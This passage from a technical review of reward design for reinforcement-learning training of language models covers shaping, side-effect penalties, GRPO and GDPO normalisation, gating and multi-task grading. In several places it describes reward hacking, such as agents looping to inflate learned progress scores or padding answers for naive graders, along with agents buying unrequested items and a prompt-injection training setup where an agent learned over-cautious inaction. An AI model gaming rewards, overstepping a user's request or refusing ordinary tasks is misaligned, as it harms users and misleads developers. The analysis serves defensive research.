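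Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that adding such a bonus never changes which policy is best, whatever potential the designer chooses. They also proved that no other form of bonus, apart from rescaling the original reward, has this guarantee unless the designer knows more about the environment.

### What the guarantee is worth with a learned potential

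The theorem concerns the best possible policy. It doesn't promise faster learning, or that a training run of limited length will find that policy.

For tasks that end, the guarantee also depends on the potential after the last step, which the designer sets to 0 to keep runs comparable. With γ = 1, the bonuses of a whole run add up to the potential of the last state minus that of the first, so the sum is the same for every run that starts on the same page. GRPO removes this sum when it subtracts the group mean, so a group whose runs all earned the same reward before shaping still gives no learning signal. Exact shaping can therefore help only an algorithm that assigns credit to single steps.

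An older result supports this. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that the bonus has the same effect as adding the potential to the learner's initial estimates of how good each action is. This gives the learner a head start, but GRPO keeps no such estimates and so cannot benefit from one.

If the designer does not set the final potential to 0, the bonuses add up to the progress at the end of the run. This gives GRPO a signal, but it is ordinary partial credit, with the risk of stalling described earlier. Suppose success earns 1, and the designer adds 0.3 times the final progress. A safe route that always reaches 75% progress but never succeeds earns 0.225. A risky route that succeeds 15% of the time, earning 1.3, and otherwise makes no progress earns 0.15 × 1.3 = 0.195 on average, so the agent learns the safe route.

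The theorem allows any function of the state as the potential, including a learned one. Even a poor model leaves the best policy unchanged as long as it stays fixed and the final potential is 0, though it sends early learning in the wrong direction. But ProgRM includes its final estimate in the reward, and MiRA adds changes in its estimate to an advantage whose baseline predicts only final success. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such methods give up the strict guarantee so that a model can learn the potential.

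The policy can then earn reward from the model's mistakes. Both progress models take the list of past actions and the current page as input, so an agent that repeats plausible actions could raise the estimate, though never above 1, without getting closer to the goal. *PROGRM* reports one mistake that did affect the policy. In some tasks, the agent had to give an article a thumbs-up, but the trained agent sometimes gave a thumbs-down. The version of ProgRM that learned from recipes had given some of these runs a high score, probably because almost every step was right.

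If developers retrain the potential function while the agent is training, they should use the same version to score the pages before and after each step. Otherwise the estimate for an unchanged page can rise between two visits, and the agent can earn reward by going in a loop.

### A correct booking with an unwanted purchase

An agent can book the right flight and also buy travel insurance that nobody asked for. A grader that checks only for the reservation misses the extra purchase. The insurance would cost the user money on a real site, but a training copy of the site erases the purchase at the next reset, so training does not discourage it unless the grader penalizes it.

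Language-model judges were very bad at identifying such side effects. The experts in the study by Lù and colleagues also marked runs that included unnecessary actions that could have unintended consequences. A GPT-4o-mini judge that read the accessibility tree found 71% of these runs, but only 7% of its warnings were correct, so deducting reward for each warning would mostly penalize runs without side effects.

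On a copy of a website, the grader can find side effects by comparing the database before and after the run. It lists every record the agent added, changed or deleted, then removes from the list the changes that the task requires and those that any visit causes, such as log entries. A developer can identify the changes that any visit causes by running a few correct demonstrations. This method doesn't work on live sites, where the developer can't see the database, and it misses effects outside the site, such as an email to a stranger.

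The size of the deduction determines what the policy learns. The table shows a group of four rollouts scored with deductions of 0, 0.5 and 1.5 for an unwanted purchase.

| Rollout | No deduction: advantage | 0.5: reward | 0.5: advantage | 1.5: reward | 1.5: advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct booking | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.34 | 1.0 | 1.39 |
| Correct booking, unwanted purchase | 1.00 | 0.5 | 0.45 | −0.5 | −0.28 |
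| No booking, no changes | −1.00 | 0.0 | −0.45 | 0.0 | 0.28 |
| No booking, unwanted purchase | −1.00 | −0.5 | −1.34 | −1.5 | −1.39 |

With the smaller deduction, the update still makes booking the flight with unwanted insurance more likely, because half the group did worse. This problem corrects itself once most rollouts book the flight. If all four rollouts in a group book it and one also buys insurance, any deduction puts that one below average, and GRPO's normalization gives it a large negative advantage even if the deduction is small.

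The larger deduction discourages the purchase from the start, but it could also teach a policy that rarely succeeds to change nothing on the website. If no rollout in a group books the flight and some buy the wrong thing, the rollouts that changed nothing get the highest advantage.

A designer can begin with a small deduction and raise it once the policy books reliably. The final amount should reflect what the user would prefer. A booking that leaves an extra item in the shopping cart is a nuisance but still better than no booking, so the deduction should stay well below 1. If the agent also buys a second non-refundable ticket, the result is worse than no booking, and the deduction should be more than 1.

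## Combining several scores for one output

A reward of 1 for the right booking, minus 0.5 for an unwanted purchase, already combines two scores. Training rewards often combine more, because a designer may want an answer to be correct, short and in the right format all at once. The usual method is a weighted sum:

r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Each r on the right is one score and each w is its weight. Masud and colleagues found that fixed sums like this are common in research on software tasks, but researchers rarely report whether they first put the scores on a common scale. A score's influence depends on its range as well as its weight. With equal weights, a score that runs from −3 to 3 can move the total six times as far as one that runs from 0 to 1.

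### Different outputs with the same advantage

GRPO adds up the scores and then normalises the total within the group. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, work from the chip company NVIDIA, showed that this order discards information. Take a group of two rollouts and two binary rewards, one for a correct answer and one for the right format. If the first rollout earns neither reward and the second earns one, the totals are 0 and 1. If the second earns both, the totals are 0 and 2. The advantages are −0.71 and 0.71 in both cases, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference. (These figures use the sample standard deviation. With the population version they would be −1 and 1.)

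Adding the scores also loses information. A correct answer in the wrong format and a wrong answer in the right format both total 1, so they get the same advantage. *BalCapRL* (2026), a study of image captioning, proves more generally that GRPO cannot distinguish two rollouts with the same weighted total, whatever mix of scores produced it.

GDPO, short for group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization, reverses the order. It first normalises each reward k separately within the group and then adds up the results:

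Aₖ = (rₖ − meanₖ) / standard deviationₖ

A = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + … + wₙAₙ

Finally, it subtracts the mean of A over the training batch and divides by the batch's standard deviation, so that the advantages don't grow with the number of rewards. Without this step, some of Liu and colleagues' runs failed to converge. In the two-rollout example, a rollout that earns one reward still gets 0.71 before the batch step, but one that earns both now gets 1.41.

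A group of four shows another effect. The advantages below use equal weights and the population standard deviation, and leave out the batch step.

| Rollout | Correct | Right format | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| D | 0 | 0 | −1.73 | −1.58 |

GDPO normalises each score separately, which gives more credit for whichever success is rarer in the group. It ranks A above B and C because only one rollout is correct, while two have the right format.

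GDPO doesn't always recover the differences between rollouts that GRPO loses. Liu and colleagues give the example of three rollouts that earn 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. All the totals are 1, so GRPO gives no signal. Under GDPO, the second reward's advantages are the negatives of the first's, so with equal weights they also sum to zero.

GDPO does keep the effect of a minor reward small in cases where GRPO inflates it. Suppose four programs are all correct, only one is tidy, and tidiness has a weight of 0.1. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels the weight, so the tidy program gets an advantage of 1.73. GDPO applies the weight after the group normalisation, so the tidy program gets 0.17 before the batch step.

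### What separate normalisation gains

*LightningRL* (2026), which trains models to write several words at once, confirms that normalising scores separately leaves fewer pairs of rollouts with nearly equal advantages. But these finer distinctions help only if they lead to better models.

Liu and colleagues tested this first on tool calling, in which a model must call functions of outside programs in a fixed output format. The format reward was 0 or 1. The correctness reward compared the call with a reference and ranged from −3 to 3. For example, a model that gets everything right except the date in a call with three parameters earns four of five points, for a reward of 6 × 0.8 − 3 = 1.8. The researchers trained two Qwen2.5 models on 4,000 examples with four rollouts each, and averaged the results over five runs.

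| Model | Training | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | none | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| | GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| | GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| | GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3B | none | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| | GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| | GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

GDPO was more accurate at both sizes, by 2.6 and 1.7 points. But the correctness reward has six times the range of the format reward, so GRPO's sum heavily favours correctness, while GDPO weights the two equally. Some of the gain in format may therefore come from the change in weighting rather than from finer distinctions. A GRPO run with both rewards scaled from 0 to 1 would have separated the two explanations.

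The different ranges may also explain the 0%. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation is a simpler way to make GRPO treat totals of 0 and 1 differently from totals of 0 and 2, but it also removes the step that enlarges differences in format when all rollouts in a group are equally correct. Those differences then can't exceed 1, while differences in correctness in other groups can reach 6.

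In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on 24,000 coding problems with three rewards. The first was the pass rate. The second gave 1 for a response of at most 4,000 tokens if the program also passed every test. The third gave 1 for any program that compiled and ran without an error. The results are averages over the four benchmarks.

| Rewards | Method | Tests passed | Responses too long | Programs with errors |
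|---|---|---|---|---|
| no training | | 37.5% | 79.4% | 34.8% |
| pass rate, length | GRPO | 60.9% | 12.3% | 21.0% |
| | GDPO | 63.4% | 12.1% | 19.6% |
| pass rate, length, no errors | GRPO | 61.9% | 15.5% | 14.2% |
| | GDPO | 62.0% | 12.1% | 12.8% |

With two rewards, GDPO passed more tests than the other method. With three, the methods tied on tests, and GDPO had fewer overlong responses and fewer errors. Adding the third reward reduced errors under both methods but lowered GDPO's pass rate by 1.4 points. A program that does nothing also runs without an error, so a model could earn some of the new reward without solving the problem.

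Two groups have since used GDPO on tasks other than coding and found it helpful. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (Chen, van Krieken and colleagues, 2026) reports about 2% higher accuracy with GDPO than with GRPO on questions about images. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), a study of image generation, used one reward for how faithfully a picture matched its description and another for how much people would like it. Training on either reward alone made the other worse, but training on both with GDPO raised faithfulness by 10.5% and the preference score by 3.5%.

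### Why a smaller weight may change little

A designer who cares more about correctness than brevity would naturally give brevity a lower weight. Liu and colleagues tried this on competition mathematics. They gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and another of 1 for any answer within 4,000 tokens, correct or not.

The length reward was much easier to earn than the correctness reward. During training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it reached its maximum within about 100 steps under both GRPO and GDPO, while correctness dropped. Correctness later recovered, but after about 400 steps it fell again under GRPO while it kept rising under GDPO.

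They then trained the 7-billion-parameter model with smaller weights on length. Before training, 85.6% of its answers on AIME, a difficult mathematics exam, were too long. After training with GRPO, the share was 2.1% with a weight of 1.0 and 2.3% with a weight of 0.5. With GDPO, the shares were 0.2% and 0.8%. Only lowering the weight to 0.25 made a clear difference, and the shares were still just 4.9% with GRPO and 3.9% with GDPO.

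The reason is that when every answer in a group is wrong, the answers differ only in length. Under GRPO, the weight cancels again. Under GDPO, a smaller weight weakens the push towards short answers, but nothing pushes the other way, so the policy still learns to be brief. The weight can decide between correctness and brevity only in groups where they favour different answers.

So the policy will probably learn to stop early on problems it can't yet solve, which may be the ones that need more reasoning. The 7-billion-parameter model's AIME accuracy fell from 55.4% before training to 50.2% with GRPO and 53.1% with GDPO, both at a weight of 1.0. Liu and colleagues don't report a run with the correctness reward alone, so the length reward's exact effect on accuracy is unknown.

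Which reward is easy to earn depends on the task and the model. In *SAW* (2026), the correctness reward levelled off early while the format reward was still changing, so the paper proposes changing the reward weights during training. Using an easy reward alone can also do harm. When Ouyang and colleagues rewarded DiffuCoder, a model that doesn't write strictly from left to right, only for valid syntax, its HumanEval score fell from 65.2% to 49.4%.

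### Paying one reward only after another

*Gating* removes the easy reward from outputs that fail at the main task. A designer who wants reward k to depend on a more important reward l replaces rₖ with

r̃ₖ = rₖ if rₗ ≥ t, otherwise 0

where t is a threshold. For the mathematics task, the model now earns the length reward only if its answer is also correct. In a group of wrong answers, short and long ones all get 0, and the policy has no reason to give up early.

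The table gives accuracy on AIME, followed by the share of answers over 4,000 tokens.

| Length weight | GRPO, plain | GDPO, plain | GRPO, gated | GDPO, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50.2%, 2.1% | 53.1%, 0.2% | 53.3%, 29.2% | 57.7%, 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 51.2%, 2.5% | 54.4%, 1.5% | 55.5%, 38.3% | 56.0%, 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 52.1%, 2.3% | 53.8%, 0.8% | 56.5%, 43.8% | 57.7%, 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 53.3%, 4.9% | 54.7%, 3.9% | 56.8%, 51.2% | 57.7%, 32.8% |

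At a weight of 1.0, gating raised GDPO's accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, but it also raised the share of overlong answers from 0.2% to 12.3%. The policy now uses more tokens on hard problems, which suits a designer who puts correctness first. That many overlong answers may be too many if every answer has to fit a strict limit.

The 2024 AIME has only 30 problems, so the gain of 4.6 points is less than one and a half problems, although the researchers sampled 16 answers to each. Across all five mathematics benchmarks, GDPO's average accuracy rose from 68.8% to 70.4%, and the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 4.9%.

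With the gate in place, adjusting the weight also controls answer length better. The share of overlong answers rises at each step down in weight, though for GDPO nearly all of the increase comes between 1.0 and 0.75. GRPO can match GDPO's accuracy if its weight is low enough. At 0.25, it averaged 70.6% over the five benchmarks, but 20.2% of its answers were too long, about four times the share with GDPO at a weight of 1.0. In this experiment, the gate accounts for most of the gain in accuracy, and GDPO mainly shortens answers.

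Chen, van Krieken and colleagues reward brevity without a fixed limit. Their model writes down the relevant facts about an image and then answers a question from those notes alone. The brevity reward is

r = c / (1 + λL)

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and L is the length of the notes relative to the average. With λ = 1, a correct answer from notes of average length earns 0.5, and one from notes half as long earns 0.67. The researchers start λ at 0 and raise it gradually, so the model can learn to write useful notes before it has to shorten them.

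### A worked example

Suppose the policy writes three programs. The first is correct but untidy, the second correct and tidy, and the third wrong but tidy. Correctness and tidiness are each scored 0 or 1, with weights of 0.4 and 0.6. In the gated version, tidiness counts only if the program is correct.

| Program | Weighted sum | GRPO advantage | Gated sum | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
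| Correct, untidy | 0.4 | −1.07 | 0.4 | −0.16 |
| Correct, tidy | 1.0 | 1.34 | 1.0 | 1.30 |
| Wrong, tidy | 0.6 | −0.27 | 0 | −1.14 |

The weighted sum ranks the wrong program above a correct one, so training discourages the correct, untidy program more strongly than the wrong one. With the same weights, GDPO gives advantages of −0.57, 0.71 and −0.14 before its batch step, which is the same wrong order. Separate normalisation preserves differences between the scores, but it doesn't determine which score matters more.

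The gate restores the order. The correct but untidy program still has a slightly negative advantage, because the heavy weight on tidiness puts it just below the group's average. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and the gate in place, its advantage is 0.32, and the wrong program's is −1.35. A designer therefore has to choose the weights with some care even when using a gate.

Without a gate, weights of 0.7 and 0.3 would also produce the right order here, but GRPO would still reward tidiness at full strength in groups where every program is wrong.

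### Where a gate is not enough

*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes a weighted-sum reward that failed. A 4-billion-parameter model learned to answer questions by searching a collection of documents. Its reward added a score for the answer to a bonus for using words from the retrieved passages, and subtracted penalties for repeated searches, badly formed searches and the total number of searches. After 1,000 steps, the training reward had risen to about 0.50, but the share of exactly correct answers had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%. Training collapsed at step 1,302. Verma suspected that the model was running out of room and doubled the maximum response length, but training collapsed again.

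Verma's remedy was a smooth gate. If f is the answer's score from 0 to 1, the reward is

r = f + f × σ(f) × (bonus − penalties), with σ(f) = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

The factor f × σ(f) is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 for a half-right one and 0.73 for a perfect one. This is useful in practice because a half-right answer still earns some credit for good searching. Verma argues that the smooth curve keeps the reward differentiable, but policy-gradient methods don't need this because they never differentiate the reward. In Verma's small experiments, the gated version did better than the plain sum.

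This gate also switches off the penalties when the answer is wrong, so twenty pointless searches reduce the reward for a successful rollout but not for a failed one. If the penalties exceed the bonus by more than about 1.37, a perfect answer earns less than a completely wrong one. It is safer to put bonuses for quality behind the gate and leave penalties for waste or damage outside it, as with the deduction for unwanted purchases in the web example.

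A gate, like the hard requirement for outage reports, provides no signal in groups where every output fails. If such groups are common, Verma recommends example solutions, partial credit or easier tasks before introducing a gate.

A gate also can't make up for a badly designed score that it controls. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (Chambon, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write fast programs, and rewarded speed only if a program was correct. Compared with training on correctness alone with the same improved tests, adding a speed reward based directly on running time raised the share of programs that were correct and at least as fast as the median human solution only from 20.6% to 21.7%, and the share of correct programs fell from 46.9% to 43.1%. A gate prevents wrong programs from getting any reward for speed, but it doesn't ensure that a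 slow, correct program gets much more reward than a wrong one.

Comparing each program's time on every test with the times of human solutions worked much better. The share of correct programs in the faster half rose to 31.3%, and about as many programs were correct as before. Still, the gate seems worth having. Chambon and colleagues point to Afterburner, an earlier system that added together scores for format, correctness and speed. It made programs more efficient overall, but the share slower than every human solution rose from 0.33% to 7.33%.

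### CorrGRPO and a second test of GDPO

CorrGRPO, the method by Hu and colleagues whose speed term appeared earlier, starts from a different problem with GRPO's division. The variance of a sum of rewards equals the sum of all their variances and covariances (a covariance measures how far two quantities vary together), so a reward with a large range can dominate it. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, the variance of the third of three rewards makes up 91% of the total, although that reward is only weakly related to the other two, which rise and fall almost together.

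CorrGRPO replaces each covariance with a correlation, which always lies between −1 and 1:

A = (r − mean) / √(Σₗ Σₘ ρₗₘ)

Here r is the weighted total, and ρₗₘ is the correlation between rewards l and m within the group. Each reward's correlation with itself is 1, and rewards that don't vary in the group drop out.

CorrGRPO has the same numerator as GRPO, so within a group it multiplies all of GRPO's advantages by the same factor. It can't distinguish rollouts with equal totals any better than GRPO can. In the example with two rollouts, it gives −0.5 and 0.5 whether the second rollout earns one reward or both. GDPO gives a stronger signal for two rewards earned together than for one, whereas CorrGRPO treats rewards that move together as largely the same signal.

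CorrGRPO differs from GRPO in how large an update each group produces. Suppose half the programs in a group pass all their tests, which is worth 0.6, and nothing else differs. GRPO gives advantages of ±1 and CorrGRPO gives ±0.3. CorrGRPO also keeps the advantages tiny when the programs differ only by a hundredth of a point in some minor score. But if two rewards with different weights are perfectly opposed in a group, the correlations add up to zero, and CorrGRPO's advantages become enormous unless the software limits them.

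Hu and colleagues used a code reward with seven parts.

| Part | Weight | Paid only if |
|---|---|---|
| Required output format | 0.05 | |
| Valid syntax | 0.05 | |
| Compiles | 0.05 | the syntax is valid |
| Runs without an error | 0.25 | the program compiles |
| Passes every test | 0.60 | the program runs |
| Structure similar to a reference solution | 0.30 | |
| Faster than the reference | 0.20 | the program passes every test |

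A wrong program can earn at most 0.70, while a correct one in the required format earns at least 1.00, so the ungated similarity score can't lift a wrong program above a correct one. But in a group where every program runs and none is correct, similarity is usually the only score that varies, so the policy learns to imitate the form of the reference solution.

They trained four sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder on 2,641 LeetCode problems. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, averaged over four benchmarks.

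| Model size | No training | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 23.84 | 25.96 | 25.95 | 28.05 |
| 1.5B | 32.48 | 35.59 | 35.40 | 36.39 |
| 3B | 41.93 | 43.29 | 43.41 | 45.56 |
| 7B | 47.64 | 47.28 | 48.88 | 51.49 |

At three of the four sizes, GDPO's average is within 0.2 points of GRPO's. Only the 7-billion-parameter model shows a gain, of 1.6 points. These results are a useful check on Liu and colleagues' claim that GDPO consistently beats GRPO, because they come from researchers who didn't invent GDPO. But those researchers had a competing method to promote, and their weighting could have put GDPO at a disadvantage. Their formulas include each weight in its score. If their GDPO runs did the same, normalising each score separately cancelled the weights, and the format check had as much influence as passing every test.

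Verma's experience is also slight evidence against separate normalisation. Verma tried four versions of a similar method on the search agent, and none beat the gated sum. One ran out of memory and another crashed, so these failures are weak evidence about the idea itself. Verma still gives a plausible explanation. Good searching tends to raise both the answer's score and the number of searches, so the penalty for searching works against the reward for the answer, and separate normalisation makes this minor penalty about as strong as the main reward.

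CorrGRPO has the highest average at every size, 0.8 to 4.2 points above GRPO's. Part of this lead may come from smaller updates. All seven scores have small ranges, so CorrGRPO's advantages are usually much smaller than GRPO's, which has much the same effect as lowering the learning rate (the size of each step in training). A GRPO run with smaller updates would show whether the correlations matter, but the comparison doesn't include one.

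### When neither reward should come first

Hu and colleagues also trained agents that use outside tools, whose output may contain instructions hidden by an attacker. One reward gave 1 if the agent completed the user's task, and the other gave 1 if the attacker failed. An agent that does nothing earns a total of 1, the same as an agent that completes the task but also obeys the attacker.

After GRPO training, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model almost never obeyed the attacker in the kind of environment it had trained in. But on another benchmark, its success rate on tasks without an attack fell from 64.75% to 30%, compared with a fall to 59.75% after CorrGRPO training. The GRPO model had probably learned a general caution that protected it in training but made it less useful elsewhere.

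A gate would break the tie between the two agents, but its effect depends on which reward is gated. If the security reward depended on completing the task, an agent that had already failed the task could leak the user's data without losing any reward. If the task reward depended on security, obeying the attacker would earn nothing, but an agent that did nothing would still earn 1. Adding training tasks without an attack would discourage inaction, since an agent could earn more on them only by completing the task.

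## Training on many kinds of task at once

Adding attack-free tasks to a training run is one example of mixing different tasks in the same run. Developers also train one model on code, tool calls, written reports and web sessions together, and each update combines groups from several of these tasks. GRPO compares rollouts only within a group, so it never compares a program directly with a report. But all groups change the same parameters, and a task has more influence if its groups produce larger or more frequent updates.

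### What dividing by the standard deviation repairs

The table shows the advantage of the better rollouts in four groups of 16, with GRPO's division by the standard deviation and without it.

| Group | With the division | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls: half score 3, half score −3 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| Programs: half pass every test | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Programs: one passes every test | 3.87 | 0.94 |
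| Reports: a judge gives half 0.72 and half 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

Without the division, a good tool call gets six times the advantage of a good program, only because tool calls are scored from −3 to 3. The division removes this difference, as would rescaling the tool-calling score to run from 0 to 1.

The last two rows show that it has the side effect of magnifying lone successes and tiny differences. It also does not address silent groups or tasks that pull the model in opposite directions.

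### The case against the division

The imbalance between whole groups is smaller than 3.87 to 1, because the harder group has only one success while the half-solved group has eight. With the division, a group's update is proportional to σ, the standard deviation of its rewards, which is 0.24 for the harder group and 0.5 for the half-solved group. Without the division, the update is proportional to σ², which is 0.06 for the harder group and 0.25 for the half-solved group. The division therefore raises the harder group's weight from 23% to 48% of the half-solved group's.

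Bay and Yearick work out what training then maximises. If p is the success rate on a task and groups are large, GRPO without the division climbs the average of p. With the division, it climbs the average of 2 arcsin √p, whose slope is

1 / √(p(1 − p))

A gain of one percentage point counts 2.3 times as much at a success rate of 5% as at 50%, and five times as much at 1%. The weighting is symmetric around 50%, so moving a task from 98% to 99% counts as much as moving one from 1% to 2%. Few developers would choose this weighting deliberately. Dr. GRPO removes it by not dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, and Liu and colleagues note in their GDPO paper that DeepSeek-V3.2 does the same.

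Dividing by the standard deviation of a group's rewards can also amplify noise, which is probably the more serious objection when some tasks have tests and others have judges. After the division, the squared advantages average 1 in every group whose rewards differ, whether they differ for a good reason or by chance. *RAGEN-2* (2026), a study of agent training, proves that the noise in a task's update is inversely proportional to the variance of its rewards. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the division improved both the quality and the variety of answers when a learned model gave the reward, but made little difference when the reward was sparse and noise-free.

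The division also distorts training on tasks whose outcomes are partly random, such as forecasting. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) shows that dividing overstates the advantage of overconfident predictions, so the policy learns to state probabilities that are too extreme. Without the division, the advantage estimates are nearly unbiased.

### The case for keeping it

In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue that dividing by the standard deviation of a question's rewards sets a sensible step size for that question. Training can take longer steps without overshooting where the curvature is low, meaning that the gradient changes slowly as the parameters move. For a simplified policy, they prove that the curvature on a question is at most a constant times p(1 − p), the variance of its rewards. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore lengthens the steps on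 questions with low reward variance, where longer steps are safe.

The proof assumes exact gradients and one correct answer per question. The speed-up for ordinary GRPO also requires that questions do not interfere with each other. In a real run on GSM8K, gradients for different questions were nearly unrelated at first but became more related as training went on.

The experiments support the argument in some conditions. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K, runs that divided by each group's standard deviation performed the same as runs without the division for about 100 steps. By step 300, the runs with the division were ahead by about 3 points on easy questions and 7 on hard ones, but the lead later narrowed. Dividing by the whole batch's standard deviation did worse than dividing by each group's. With a 7-billion-parameter model that could already solve most of its training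 questions, all three versions finished with about the same performance over three runs.

Such a comparison can mislead if the runs take steps of different sizes. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that dropping the division shrinks the advantage of a lone success nearly threefold in a group of 8, and up to tenfold in groups of 64 to 128. Ge and colleagues used AdamW, which cancels most of a uniform change in scale, so step size alone is unlikely to explain their result.

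The experiments together suggest deciding task by task whether to use the division. It is useful where tests give exact results and success rates vary widely. Where a judge supplies the score, it seems safer to rescale the reward to a common range without the division. This is an inference from separate experiments, so it would be worth testing both rules in one run. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a more drastic solution, which was to train only on tasks that a program can check so that noise from a reward model could not dominate the updates. The developers give this as their reason, not as the result of a comparison.

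### Easy tasks crowd out hard ones

Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Task GRPO*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on three kinds of puzzle: Countdown (reach a target number by arithmetic), Zebra puzzles (work out who owns what from clues) and ARC (infer a rule from examples). Ordinary GRPO sampled the three equally, but the model improved most on Countdown and lagged on the other two. GRPO gets no training signal from a prompt when all the sampled answers earn the same reward. This happened much more often with ARC than with Zebra, so ARC contributed less to training than its share of the prompts would suggest.

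Discarding silent groups (those whose responses all get the same reward) and sampling replacements, as DAPO does, makes this imbalance worse. For example, two tasks might each supply 64 prompts, with 75% of groups silent on the first task and 25% on the second. Discarding the silent groups leaves 16 from the first task and 48 from the second. If replacements are drawn from both tasks together, most of those kept will also come from the second.

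Ramesh and colleagues instead fix each task's share after removing the silent groups. If a fraction ρ of a task's groups is silent, their sampler draws about 1/(1 − ρ) times as many prompts for that task, up to a cap. In the example, it draws four times as many for the first task and 1.33 times as many for the second.

Their method also changes the shares during training. A task gains weight if the sum

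improvement + λ × average reward

is low compared with the other tasks. An earlier version looked only at the reward, and nearly all the weight went to whichever task was worst at the time. The improvement term spreads it out. On nine tasks (three puzzles at three levels of difficulty), a high λ raised accuracy on the worst task by 16 points over GRPO and 6 over DAPO, though average accuracy fell. With a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions and ARC, the gain over DAPO on the worst task was 12.6 points.

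This method needs rewards that mean the same thing on every task. A tool-calling task with an average score of 0 on a scale from −3 to 3 is halfway to full marks, yet it would look worse than a coding task with an average of 0.3. A task with a broken grader would be a greater problem, because it scores 0 and never improves, so its weight keeps rising. All the tasks in these experiments had answers that a program could check, and Ramesh and colleagues leave open whether the method works with other kinds of reward.

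### Choosing a grader for each task

Most systems use fixed routing. Each training prompt is labeled by type, and the software sends its rollouts to the grader for that type. This is predictable, but someone has to supply a grader for every type. Under any routing rule, all rollouts in a group need the same grader, or their advantages will reflect differences between graders instead of differences between outputs.

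*RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses an agent based on GPT-5 to choose a grader for each training example. The agent starts with a library that contains one general reward model. If nothing in the library suits the example, the agent adds a grader, either by searching the model-sharing site Hugging Face for a specialised reward model with fewer than 10 billion parameters, or by planning up to five scoring schemes and writing a Python script for the best one.

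The experiments used two 8-billion-parameter models, each trained for 80 steps on a mixture of mathematics, programming, translation and chat. The reward methods compared included individual reward models, each used for every task, GPT-5 as the judge for every task, and rules written by people that fixed the scoring method for each kind of task. Those rules used exact match for mathematics, tests for code, a reward model for chat, and an equal mix of word overlap and a reward model for translation.

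| Grader | Llama: average | Llama: GSM8K | Qwen: average | Qwen: GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no training | 37.8 | 60.5 | 29.1 | 32.0 |
| best single reward model that outputs only a score | 31.7 | 16.2 | 35.1 | 0.0 |
| reward model that writes a critique | 34.1 | 44.6 | 39.1 | 51.7 |
| GPT-5 judge | 39.9 | 72.0 | 45.9 | 92.0 |
| fixed routing | 33.6 | 42.4 | 44.4 | 95.3 |
| RLAR | 41.7 | 73.6 | 47.2 | 93.7 |

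Feng and colleagues report relative gains of 10.4% and 61.9% over the untrained models, which amount to 3.9 and 18.0 points. RLAR's lead over the GPT-5 judge is only 1.8 and 1.3 points, but it used a quarter of the GPU time and 24 million tokens, compared with about 120 million for the judge.

Much of the change in GSM8K scores probably reflects formatting. GSM8K required four hash signs before the answer, while the other mathematics dataset required a box. The three score-only reward models did not distinguish between the two formats, and Qwen learned to box every answer, so its GSM8K score fell to zero. The fixed routing is also a doubtful baseline. It rewarded Llama for exactly what GSM8K measures, yet Llama's score fell by 18 points, which suggests something else went wrong in that run.

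A separate test isolated the choice of grader. On 400 examples from RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, the best single model chose the right answer in 87.2% of cases. An agent that selected one of 50 models for each example reached 90.4%, and perfect selection would have reached 93.5%. Averaging the scores of all 50 models did much worse, at 51.5%.

The agent wrote 118 grading scripts, and 112 of them ran. The weak point is the check on new scripts, which only required a script to accept a minimal example and return a number without an error. This doesn't establish that better answers get higher scores. Some of the scripts score keyword presence or length, so a policy could raise its score by listing keywords or padding its answer. One safeguard is to run each new script on a few answers of known quality, including empty and padded ones, before using it in training.

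Downloaded graders carry a different risk, which Feng and colleagues call "readme hacking". The agent judges a reward model largely by its documentation, so a false description could get the model into the library. This risk matters because, in their count of more than 8,000 training samples, 96.4% of grading calls went to learned reward models and over half went to a single one. Disabling the written scripts still lowered results in mathematics and coding.

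### How open models combined their tasks

Three technical reports from NVIDIA describe different ways to train one open-weight model on many tasks.

*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a 120-billion-parameter model that first trained on 21 environments at once, with 256 prompts per update and 16 rollouts for each. The developers removed prompts that the model always solved and ordered the rest by difficulty. A rubric scored responses to complicated instructions, and a learned reward model scored conversation. For many agent tasks, the reward measured how closely a single action matched an expert's. About 2% of the prompts, later 1%, asked for brief reasoning, and their reward also favored short answers. The model then trained on repairing whole repositories in a separate stage, because those rollouts are slow and would have held up the others. Tests provided a binary reward for this stage.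 The last stage used only the reward model for conversation.

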